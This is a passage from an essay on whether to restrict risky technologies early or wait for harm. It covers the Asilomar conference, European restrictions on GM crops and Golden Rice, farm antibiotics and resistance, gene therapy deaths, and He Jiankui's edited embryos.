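Twenty years after the conference, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported "literally millions of experiments" without any documented hazard to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the early fears of monstrous microbes "greatly overstated" but also call the process a remarkable success. There may be no documented harm because there was almost no danger, which is as simple an explanation as that scientists saw a danger and prevented a disaster by taking precautions.

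Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. If strict containment had been holding back dangerous organisms, some harm should have appeared once the NIH relaxed the rules and the number of experiments soared, but none did. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, adds that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed, so one of the main barriers was less effective than planned. This evidence comes from ordinary experiments in ordinary strains. We can infer much less from it about the work with dangerous pathogens and toxin genes that the scientists ruled out in 1975, because nobody tested that work in the same way.

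It is also unclear how much the precautions would have achieved against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and procedures that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches, but if it could destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

The moratorium may still have been justified. A small chance of a very large harm can warrant caution, and the initial restrictions were light, pausing two kinds of experiment for seven months. Grace finds that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. But the case is not evidence against waiting. A government that had ignored recombinant DNA until someone fell ill would have had no reason to regret it, at least with respect to the hazards discussed at Asilomar.

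### What the conference left out

The organisers deliberately kept weapons and ethics off the agenda. Berg and Singer explain that there was too little time and that genetic engineering of animals and people seemed too remote to discuss usefully. Others had thought the subject urgent for years. When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people argued until midnight, mostly about human engineering and the memory of Hitler. Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards, according to an account Cobb quotes.

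Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend the 1975 conference. Cobb thinks he would have improved the participants' understanding of those weapons, though one working group did recommend an international ban on military uses. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they also spent little time on anything more than five years away, because they already had enough to deal with. The narrow agenda probably helped them agree within four days, but it also meant that the conference usually cited as a model of foresight in biology covered only experiments that people were about to do.

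The public had no vote either, though sixteen journalists attended. A group called Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is that scientists learned to govern themselves as a way of securing both public trust and their own freedom. In Hurlbut's view, this approach won acquiescence for a time but eventually produced "reactive distrust". Berg believed instead that scientists had earned trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work before anyone else did.

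In Cambridge, eight citizens with no stake in the research studied it for several months, and the city council then adopted rules close to the NIH's. Wider participation would therefore not necessarily have led to a ban, and the scientists may have given up some legitimacy to avoid a threat that was smaller than they feared. But Cambridge is only one city, and its two major universities may make it unrepresentative.

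Berg doubted that anyone could repeat the exercise. In a passage reprinted in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, he wrote that in 1975 the scientists had settled the issue before opposition became entrenched, whereas later controversies often involved commercial interests and ethical and religious conflicts. Michael Imperiale told NPR that the original participants could keep things more or less under control because so few people did this kind of work (Michigan Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025).

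An anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 was meant to correct the omissions. More than 300 people attended, including social scientists, artists, regulators and 60 early-career "next-generation leaders". *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) lists five themes: pathogen research and biological weapons, the combination of AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms outside laboratories, and how to frame the future of biotechnology. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who attended, had recently joined a call to halt work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

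Participants in the 2025 Asilomar conference did not produce a joint statement. They could instead sign separate "entreaties", each of which needed at least 30 signatories. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025) describes several of them. One accepts that some experiments are too dangerous to do and asks for "red lines", but leaves others to draw them. The one on AI makes non-binding recommendations, and the one on altering human embryos calls for an international debate. On releasing engineered organisms, participants talked more about how to deliberate than about what to forbid. Bossu writes for Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of genetic modification, and sees a retreat from 1974, when scientists were at least willing to stop. A fairer comparison might be that the biologists of 1975 agreed on rules for one technique in a few dozen laboratories after excluding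 the hardest questions, while the 2025 participants took up those questions and could not agree.

### Crops and the price of a false alarm

Distrust mattered more once genetically modified (GM) organisms left the laboratory. American farmers began planting GM soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996. Some tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, while others make a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that kills certain insects. The first big shipments reached Europe that autumn. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had long insisted was safe. European shoppers had good reason to doubt official reassurance, and they had little to gain from crops whose main benefits went to farmers.

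After October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crop for more than five years, although no law required it to stop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn. Two years later a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe. Europe has since imported large amounts of GM soy as animal feed, but the only GM crop its farmers have grown on any scale is one type of maize, mostly in Spain.

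The harm that Europeans feared has not appeared. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reviewed more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from existing GM crops was less safe than other food. Western Europeans, who had eaten little GM food, served as a rough control group for North Americans, who had eaten it for some twenty years. The committee found no difference that it could link to GM food in the trends for cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease and several other conditions. Comparing whole populations should reveal a large effect but would miss a small one.

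The same committee did find a danger that had grown gradually. As farmers sprayed glyphosate on the same fields year after year, weeds evolved resistance to it, and these weeds are now a major agricultural problem in many places. Insects can evolve resistance to Bt crops in the same way, but American regulators acted early. They required growers to plant some ordinary crops nearby as a refuge, so that susceptible insects would survive and breed with resistant ones. Resistance developed slowly where farmers planted refuges and reached damaging levels in some places where they did not. There was no comparable rule for glyphosate. The most useful early restriction on GM crops was therefore a narrow one that targeted a known mechanism and had little to do with the public's fears.

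Europe may have lost fairly little from the broader alarm. The National Academies found that Bt crops had cut insecticide use and often raised farmers' incomes, but saw no sign that GM crops had made national yields grow faster. The argument that the alarm caused large losses rests mainly on Golden Rice.

Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced Golden Rice in 2000. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, about half of whom die within twelve months. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice, but its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 after farmers' groups, Greenpeace and others sued. The judges pointed to a lack of scientific consensus on safety and invoked the precautionary principle.

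In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used the option-value method to infer the perceived costs of approving Golden Rice in India. Given the health benefits that earlier studies had estimated, they found that these costs must have been at least $199 million a year for the government to keep waiting. They calculated that India had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade of delay.

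The estimate assumes that farmers could have planted the rice from the early 2000s. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture in the Philippines, dispute this. They argue that breeders were still struggling to produce a variety that yielded well, and that opponents had done little to slow them. The first version also contained very little beta-carotene, and one with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. If a usable variety was not ready until the late 2010s, opponents are responsible for hardly any of those 1.4 million years. The total also depends on how many poor families would have bought yellow rice, and how many would have received vitamin capsules anyway. The objection is weaker for the years after 2021, because Philippine regulators had approved a variety by then and a court later revoked the approval.

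The alarm over GM crops also lasted longer than the one over recombinant DNA. NIH officials could loosen their rules when the evidence changed, and the researchers bound by those rules pressed them to do so. In the EU, a few governments could block an approval, and politicians gained little by reopening the subject. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that regulators treated a plant with one known genetic change more strictly than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the same law as older GM crops, even if they contain no foreign DNA.

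The European Commission proposed lighter rules for such "new genomic techniques" in 2023, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Plants with changes that could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding would be exempt from most GM rules, unless breeders edited them to tolerate herbicides or make an insecticide. The member states and Parliament still had to approve the text, and the rules would then apply only after two more years. Golden Rice would not qualify for the exemption because it carries genes from maize and a bacterium.

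## Antibiotics and resistance: early warning, slow harm, late action

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics much as weeds evolve resistance to glyphosate, but with far deadlier results. Antibiotics were among the first products of industrial biotechnology, and by the summer of 1945 American factories were growing penicillin mould in huge aerated tanks. Nobody can say at what dose the drugs became dangerous, because each use adds a little to a shared danger.

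The danger from antibiotic resistance has taken decades to build, which ought to make antibiotics a favourable case for the waiting strategy. Experts knew about resistance before penicillin was in general use, but most governments took decades to restrict one of the least valuable uses of antibiotics, fattening farm animals.

### How each use adds to the danger

In any large population of bacteria, a few cells may happen to carry a gene that protects them from a particular drug. The drug kills most of the others, the survivors multiply, and a larger share of the next generation is resistant. Suppose that one cell in a million is resistant at first, and that a course of treatment kills 99.99 percent of the susceptible cells but none of the resistant ones. After one course, about 1 percent of the surviving bacteria are resistant. If they grow back and meet the drug again, the share rises to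 about 99 percent. (Real infections are messier. The immune system kills many of the survivors, and resistant cells often grow more slowly when no drug is present.)

Resistant bacteria then spread from one person or animal to another. They can also pass copies of their plasmids to other bacteria, sometimes of a different species. One plasmid may carry resistance to several drugs, so using any one of those drugs favours bacteria that can survive them all.

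### Warnings from 1940 to 1969

In December 1940, *An Enzyme from Bacteria able to Destroy Penicillin* (Abraham and Chain, 1940) described one of the defences that bacteria already had against penicillin. Both men belonged to the Oxford team developing the drug, and the team did not publish its first report on treating patients until the following year.

Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin in 1928, gave a more public warning in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945). He said that researchers could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to too little of the drug, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little and infects his wife with the resistant bacteria that result. She dies of pneumonia because the drug no longer works. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin,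 use enough." He worried about underdosing and sales in shops, and did not mention unnecessary prescriptions or use on farms.

Britain acted quickly on the danger that Fleming described. In 1947 Parliament made penicillin prescription-only, partly for fear of resistance, as the historian Claas Kirchhelle (2018) recounts in *Swann Song*. The rule was binding and came long before resistance was killing people in large numbers, but Parliament loosened it for farms in 1953.

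Researchers at an American drug company found in 1949 that small, regular doses of antibiotics made animals grow faster on less feed. The United States licensed these growth promoters in 1951. Britain, short of food and foreign currency, followed in 1953, and its officials were keener on the idea than many farmers were. Health officials objected that the 1947 law existed to prevent indiscriminate use. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist, replied that doctors and vets could turn to other antibiotics if penicillin stopped working. The agriculture minister privately called the change a medical experiment, but the government had no laboratories that could monitor the results. Sales of medicated feed rose more than sixfold between 1954 and 1959.

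By 1960 the vet Herbert Williams Smith had found that farm workers and the animals in their care carried largely the same resistant strains. When he presented his evidence to a government subcommittee, Braude asked for conclusive proof that resistant bacteria from farms had harmed anyone, and Williams Smith had none. The bacteriologist James Howie then offered the members a choice between no change, general permission for antibiotics in feed, and a complete ban, which he thought would be very difficult. These options made no change look moderate, and the subcommittee left the existing growth promoters alone.

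Its members also believed that bacteria inherited resistance only from their parents, so it would fade on any farm that stopped using the drugs. In 1965 Naomi Datta and E. S. Anderson showed that *Salmonella* from outside the laboratory could pass resistance to other bacteria. Anderson's team was also tracking a strain called Type 29. The team found it in nine samples from the six months to April 1962, none of them resistant. Three years later they found it in 800 samples, of which 784 were resistant. Investigators traced most of the resistant outbreaks to one calf dealer in Sussex, who sold the animals with kits of antibiotics. Officials had no legal power to stop the dealer.

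The ministries of health and agriculture spent the next two years arguing over what a new review should cover. Late in 1967, a resistant strain of *E. coli* killed 15 infants in Teesside, in northern England. Nobody established that the strain came from a farm, but a BBC programme linked the deaths to farm antibiotics, and further delay became politically impossible. The government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. Its 1969 report recommended banning growth promoters that doctors also relied on, such as penicillin and the tetracyclines, and allowing the rest.

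### From warnings to binding rules

Britain's Swann ban took effect in 1971, less than four years after the Teesside deaths, so most of the delay came before the public and ministers took notice. But vets could still prescribe the banned drugs, and Kirchhelle concludes that the reforms reduced neither total antibiotic use nor resistance. The distinction between medical and non-medical antibiotics also proved unreliable. Farmers were free to feed poultry avoparcin, which doctors did not use. *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock* explains that bacteria resistant to avoparcin could also survive vancomycin, a hospital drug of last resort.

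Sweden went further in 1986 by banning all antibiotic growth promoters. Swedish farmers had asked for the ban two years earlier, although nearly all the country's pig and broiler feed contained the drugs at the time. When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, the EU asked it for scientific evidence to justify keeping the ban, according to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*. The EU phased out growth promoters in its own market and banned the last of them from January 2006.

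In the United States, a task force of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported on the problem in 1972. In 1977 the agency proposed ending the use of penicillin and tetracyclines to promote growth in livestock, but Congress asked for more research and the FDA never held the hearings it had planned. It eventually persuaded manufacturers to remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics. Since January 2017 it has been illegal for farmers to use these drugs for growth, and they have needed a vet's authorisation to put them in feed or water for any other purpose.

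The length of the delay depends on which warning it is measured from. Kirchhelle notes that American bacteriologists were already warning about resistance on farms in 1951, so the table also includes that date. All figures are differences between calendar years.

| Binding rule | Years since the 1940 enzyme paper | Since Fleming's lecture (1945) | Since the first farm warnings (1951) | Since the Swann report (1969) |
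|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's partial ban, 1971 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 2 |
| Sweden's full ban, 1986 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 17 |
| EU's full ban, 2006 | 66 | 61 | 55 | 37 |
| US limits, 2017 | 77 | 72 | 66 | 48 |

The first two columns overstate the delay, because neither the enzyme paper nor Fleming gave anyone a reason to regulate animal feed. Counting from 1951 is fairer to the people who raised the alarm, but 1969 is a fairer start for judging governments, which by then had an official report recommending what to do. Even counting from 1969, the EU took 37 years to complete its restrictions, and the United States took 48 to impose narrower ones.

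Denmark shows what somewhat earlier action could achieve. It banned avoparcin in 1995 and virginiamycin, another growth promoter, in 1998, and its farmers had stopped using the rest by the end of 1999. About 73 percent of the *Enterococcus faecium* (a gut bacterium) that Danish monitors collected from broilers in 1995 resisted vancomycin-type drugs, compared with about 6 percent in 2000. In pigs, resistance barely changed until farmers also cut back on tylosin, another antibiotic, because the same bacteria tended to carry resistance to both. Total antibiotic use in Danish livestock roughly halved between 1994 and 2001, although farmers treated more sick piglets after they stopped using the last growth promoters. The change cost pig farmers about one euro per animal, or 1 percent of production costs.

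These results show that at least some resistance is reversible, which Anderson had doubted in 1965. They are weaker evidence that lives were saved, because few Danes had been falling ill with vancomycin-resistant bacteria, so any drop in deaths would have been hard to detect.

### Counting the deaths

Some people who die of a resistant infection would have died even if it had been treatable, so researchers make two estimates. Deaths *attributable* to resistance are those that would not have happened if the infections had been treatable. Deaths *associated* with resistance are those that would not have happened without the infections. If 100 patients die of resistant infections and 76 would have died even if the drugs had worked, 100 deaths are associated with resistance and 24 are attributable to it, which is close to the global ratio.

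The fullest estimates come from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*:

| Year | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths | Attributable deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 million | 4.78 million | 19.8 |
| 2019 | 1.20 million | 4.94 million | 15.5 |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million | 14.5 |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million | 20.4 |

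An earlier study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), put the 2019 totals slightly higher, at 1.27 million deaths attributable to resistance and 4.95 million associated with it.

To get these numbers, the researchers start with deaths involving sepsis, the organ failure that severe infection can cause. They estimate what share of these deaths came from each type of infection and each species of bacterium, how often that species was resistant, and how much resistance raised the risk of death. The 520 million records they used were very unevenly spread. For example, the data linking sepsis to underlying causes of death came from only 23 countries, so the ranges are wide. The estimate of attributable deaths in 1990 runs from 0.84 to 1.27 million, so it isn't certain that the total rose between then and 2019.

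The total stayed flat because opposing trends offset each other. Vaccines, cleaner water and better hospital care greatly reduced deaths from sepsis, and would by themselves have cut the 1990 figure for associated deaths by about 3.1 million. A larger and older population cancelled most of that gain. Resistance also became more common, which added about 675,000 associated deaths a year by 2019. Population growth and ageing also account for most of the forecast rise to 2050. Naghavi and colleagues expect 39.1 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050.

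Surveillance is still patchy. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), estimates that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant in 2023. By 2026, 173 countries had a resistance plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 percent of countries said they had both funded and fully carried out their plan. Because governments assess themselves, the true share may be lower. At the United Nations in 2024, governments set a goal of cutting deaths associated with resistance by 10 percent from their 2019 level by 2030. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that two years later, action lagged far behind those commitments.

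### Why alarm among experts was not enough

Resistance kills more than a million people a year, but these deaths are easy to overlook because hardly any of them look like deaths from resistance. Health statistics usually assign each death to a single underlying cause, so if a cancer patient catches a resistant infection from a drip and dies, they record a death from cancer. The victims are also scattered across every country, and a growing share are over 70, when death surprises people less.

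The benefits of antibiotics are much easier to see than the harm. A patient gets better and a farmer's pigs gain weight, while almost all of the harm from added resistance falls on strangers. A farmer who gave up growth promoters alone would have borne the whole cost and made no measurable difference to resistance in the country. This may be why Swedish farmers, who had been trying a voluntary policy since 1981, asked for a law.

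People who wanted to keep using the drugs could also dispute where any particular resistant strain had come from. Williams Smith could show that resistant bacteria moved between animals and people, but to meet Braude's demand for proof of harm, he would have had to trace a death back to a farm. Anderson came much closer, thanks to a national laboratory service that could identify individual strains. Researchers still disagree about how much of the resistance in human infections comes from agriculture, as Kirchhelle (2018) notes in *Pharming animals*. This uncertainty is real, and it makes the benefit of any farm restriction hard to estimate.

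For several decades, the supply of new drugs made resistance look manageable. Braude's argument that doctors could switch to another antibiotic was reasonable in 1953, when companies were discovering new ones quickly. It is weaker now because most antibiotics in late development are variants of older types, and bacteria often resist them already.

Teesside was the closest thing to a warning shot, and it led to a committee, a report and a law. But the deaths had several possible explanations, including poor hospital hygiene, and the law dealt with only part of the problem. No later event has forced governments everywhere to act at once. Resistance usually rises by a percentage point or two at a time, and each new figure is close to what experts had predicted.

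### The benefits of antibiotics and the cost of delay

A defender of waiting can reply that antibiotics have almost certainly saved far more lives than resistance has taken. Someone with an untreatable infection is usually no worse off than a patient in 1930, when nobody had antibiotics, so most deaths attributed to resistance are deaths that the drugs used to prevent. Many people still die because they can't get antibiotics at all. Naghavi and colleagues calculate that better hospital care and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, more than twice the number they attribute to resistance over the same period. Holding penicillin back in 1945 until someone had solved resistance would have been a terrible mistake.

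But governments could have let doctors treat the sick with antibiotics while keeping the drugs out of animal feed, as Britain's law did until 1953. The lives saved in hospitals therefore don't justify the growth promoters, whose benefit was cheaper meat. Judging by Denmark, giving them up would have cost very little, and compared with allowing only medical use, the restrictions came decades too late.

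The number of people who died because of the delay is much less certain. If resistance had stayed at its 1990 level, 2019 would have had about 675,000 fewer deaths associated with it. At the global ratio of attributable to associated deaths, perhaps 160,000 of those would be attributable to resistance. Human medicine accounts for an unknown but probably large part of the rise in resistance, so even a perfectly timed ban on growth promoters would have prevented only some of these deaths.

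## Gene therapy and edited embryos: learning from patients, and a line crossed

Few technologies suit the strategy of waiting until risks become salient better than gene therapy, which treats disease by adding a gene to a patient's cells or changing one that is already there. The danger tends to rise gradually with the dose, and nobody knows beforehand which dose will be too much. But the harm falls on identified patients, and investigators in a trial know what each patient received, on which day and at what dose. They can usually trace the cause of the harm, whereas doctors can hardly ever tell which use of an antibiotic bred the bacteria that killed a patient. A regulator can then stop the next patient from receiving the same treatment.

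### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Medication controlled it well enough for him to lead an active life. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust* reports that he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in the hope of helping others with the disorder. Researchers led by James Wilson had put a working OTC gene into an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, and infused it into an artery leading to the liver. The trial tested safety at six increasing doses, and Gelsinger's group received the highest. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, his organs failed, and he died on 17 September 1999, four days after the infusion.

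The researchers had seen warnings. *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, a review of the field, recounts that two monkeys had died of similar liver damage before the trial. The trial's plan also required the researchers to halt if even one participant had a "Grade III" reaction, a severe one on the plan's scale. In a notice to Wilson, the FDA (2002) alleged that they continued the trial after one participant's blood tests showed liver damage of that grade on 25 June 1998. Seven weeks after those tests, Wilson told the university's review board that the treatment had caused no significant toxicity. In his next annual report, sent five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, he assured the board that "all participants have remained well."

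The FDA also alleged that the researchers treated people who did not qualify, including Gelsinger, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher* (2000). One participant had an ammonia level of 91 the day before the infusion, when the limit was 70. In October 1998 a monkey that had received the virus fell ill within two days, and the FDA said the researchers never told participants that high doses had caused a dangerous clotting disorder in animals.

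The trial plan already set out the correct response to a severe reaction, and nearly fifteen months passed between the first one and Gelsinger's death. The review boards could not enforce that response because they relied on the researchers for information. The FDA had less excuse because it knew of at least one severe reaction. After that reaction, in the fourth dose group, it required the team to treat one more participant in the group and let the trial continue.

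After Gelsinger died, officials acted fairly fast. In January 2000 the FDA suspended all of the Penn institute's gene therapy trials. The NIH found that researchers using similar viruses had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. By March the two agencies were requiring trial sponsors to submit safety monitoring plans. The legal case was not settled until February 2005, when Penn and a children's hospital in Washington agreed to pay about $1 million between them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005). Wilson agreed not to sponsor a clinical trial for five years. The institutions and researchers did not admit the allegations and maintained that their conduct had been lawful. Penn made safety training compulsory and began monitoring high-risk studies itself, and the FDA inspected more gene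 therapy researchers.

The death also held the field back for years, according to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, reposted 22 years later. By then, 11 people had joined a new gene therapy trial for Gelsinger's disease, and no serious safety problems had appeared.

### Leukaemia after a successful treatment

Gene therapy had its first clear success around the time Gelsinger died. Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID) are born without a working immune system and usually die in infancy unless doctors can give them one. The best treatment is a bone-marrow transplant from a matched sibling. *Gene Therapies for Primary Immune Deficiencies* describes two trials for children who had no such donor, one in France and one in Britain, with ten patients each. Doctors removed blood stem cells, used a modified mouse virus to insert the missing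 gene, and returned the cells to the child.

Eighteen of the 20 survived, and most developed lasting immunity. But *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* reports that six developed leukaemia two to 14 years after treatment, and one of them died of it. (*CRISPR Gene Therapy* counts five cases, perhaps because the last appeared so late.) The virus inserts the gene it carries into the patient's chromosomes, along with strong switches that can turn on nearby genes. In some cells it had landed near *LMO2*, a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active. Further mutations then turned some of those cells into leukaemia.

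The first case appeared in August 2002. When American regulators learned of a second, in January 2003, they halted all trials that used this family of viruses in blood stem cells. They eased the halt in April, after an advisory committee discussed safeguards (*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*). Meanwhile, researchers redesigned the virus to remove the strong switches. In 2014 they reported on nine boys who had received the new version. One had died of an infection he had when he entered the trial, seven had recovered their T cells (the immune cells they had lacked), and none had leukaemia after a median of almost three years. That is too short to rule out a cancer that can take 14 years to appear, though the researchers found fewer insertions near *LMO2*.

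Wildavsky's claim that there is no learning without error fits this case well. Researchers knew that an inserted virus could in principle cause cancer, but thought it unlikely. Other patients gave little warning, because children treated similarly for a different immune deficiency had insertions near the same gene, yet for many years none developed leukaemia. A regulator who demanded proof of safety first would have left the X-SCID boys with riskier transplants from poorly matched donors, and might still not have discovered the problem.

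The lesson did not fully carry over to other diseases. Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease in boys, uses a newer type of virus that researchers expected to be safer, but its designers gave the virus another strong switch to turn on the added gene. By 2024, 7 of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancers.

### Approved treatments and the deaths of 2025

Newer tools can change a gene in place. CRISPR, the best known, cuts DNA at a chosen point. In 2023 Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, became the first CRISPR therapy to win FDA approval (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). Technicians edit a patient's blood stem cells in the laboratory so that the cells make a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients whom doctors had followed long enough went at least a year without a severe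 pain crisis. Doctors in Philadelphia have since treated a baby whose disorder, like Gelsinger's, made ammonia build up in his blood. They corrected a single letter of DNA in his liver cells and delivered the editing tool in fatty particles, which avoided the risks of using a virus.

For muscle diseases, companies still use viruses to deliver the gene, at very high doses because it has to reach muscles throughout the body. The American company Sarepta sells one such treatment, Elevidys, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys boys' muscles. In March 2025 Sarepta disclosed that a 16-year-old had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and in June that a 15-year-old had died in the same way. Neither could walk any longer, and Sarepta then stopped supplying the drug to patients who could not walk. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had also died of liver failure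 in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy.

On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. By the end of the month the FDA had let shipments resume for patients who could still walk, and in November it limited the approval to those patients and added its strongest type of warning. The restriction came eight months after the first disclosed death, much faster than the restrictions on farm antibiotics. Some families opposed even the brief pause, because the boys lose muscle while they wait.

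Yet regulators had good reason to expect liver damage. In 2018 Wilson, the researcher from the Gelsinger case, had reported that a monkey died of acute liver failure after a high dose of a related virus. Four boys with a different muscle disease died in 2020 and 2021 after another company's high-dose treatment. Even so, in 2024 a senior FDA official overruled the agency's own reviewers to extend Elevidys to boys who could not walk. Doctors learned something about one product from the 2025 deaths, but the general danger was already salient to experts.

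The deaths also hurt the company, which gives other firms a reason to be careful. By July 2026 sales of Elevidys were falling and Sarepta had hired a new chief executive, according to Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*. Competition probably explains some of the decline in sales.

### Why embryos are a harder case

Editing an embryo changes nearly every cell of the person who develops from it, including the eggs or sperm, so the change can be passed on to their children. It could also be much cheaper than gene therapy for existing patients, which routinely costs millions of dollars. Undark cites an estimate of a few thousand dollars for editing an embryo.

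Doctors would find it much harder to learn from their mistakes with edited embryos. They can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and CRISPR often edits some cells and not others, so an embryo can pass the test and still carry serious errors in its untested cells. If the child later falls ill, doctors may not be able to tell whether the edit was responsible.

Harm might also take decades to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that clinics produced 100 edited children a year and that an error caused disease at age 20. About 2,000 children would carry the edit before the first fell ill. In the X-SCID trials, by contrast, the first leukaemias appeared within about three years, and there were only 20 patients. Doctors cannot reverse the treatment in either case. They can stop treating new patients, but that helps only if the warning comes before many others have been treated.

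Opponents often argue that heritable edits would be hard to remove from the human population, but this seems a weaker argument when only a few children are edited. A person with an edit in one copy of a gene passes it to half of their children on average, so if every carrier has two children, the expected number of carriers descended from one edited person stays at one in each generation. A few edited children would leave the gene pool almost unchanged, and their descendants could screen embryos for the edit. This reasoning would not apply to widespread use. The more immediate problem is that the first edited children would bear a risk they could not consent to.

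### The line that He Jiankui crossed

Experts had anticipated this. In 2015 Chinese scientists edited human embryos that had no chance of developing, causing an international uproar and calls for a moratorium, as MPR News' *Breaking taboo, Swedish scientist seeks to edit DNA of healthy human embryos* (2016) recounts. That December an international summit in Washington, modeled on Asilomar, concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement on the proposed use.

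The danger of embryo editing falls gradually as the tools improve, and nobody can say exactly when they will be safe enough. But starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is a single act that everyone can recognise, so the scientists could agree on a fairly clear line without agreeing on how dangerous the technology was. The conditions for lifting the restriction were much vaguer, because the summit didn't say who would decide when society had agreed.

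In November 2018, as scientists gathered in Hong Kong for the second summit, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus by washing the sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV.

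Reviewers had caught none of this. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had forged the ethical approval and had sent other people to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive volunteers, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment. The project appeared in China's register of clinical trials only after the twins were born. Several American scientists had known of the plan, and at least one knew of the pregnancy months before the announcement. Some advised He Jiankui against it, but none spoke out publicly. Like the Penn review boards, the Chinese system relied on researchers to report honestly.

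A 2003 guideline from China's health ministry forbade the use of edited embryos in pregnancies but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui under a general law against illegal medical practice, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. By then a third edited child had been born. In March 2021, 27 months after the announcement, China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo in a person, punishable by up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious and up to seven if they are especially serious.

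The 2015 agreement did not stop one researcher, but it probably made the response faster and more united. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, and hardly anyone had to be persuaded that it broke a rule. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead. Since then no one has publicly reported another birth from an edited embryo.

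It is still unclear whether the twins were harmed. He Jiankui has said they are healthy, but independent doctors have published no examination of them. The announcement was therefore a warning about scientists' willingness to break the rules, but researchers learned very little from it about the technique's safety.

### A proposed moratorium and the companies

In May 2025 three organisations of gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing, in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They asked governments to strengthen their bans, and called for limits on funding and equipment for anyone who ignores them. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. The signatories have a stake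 in this, since their members sell or develop treatments for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in those treatments.

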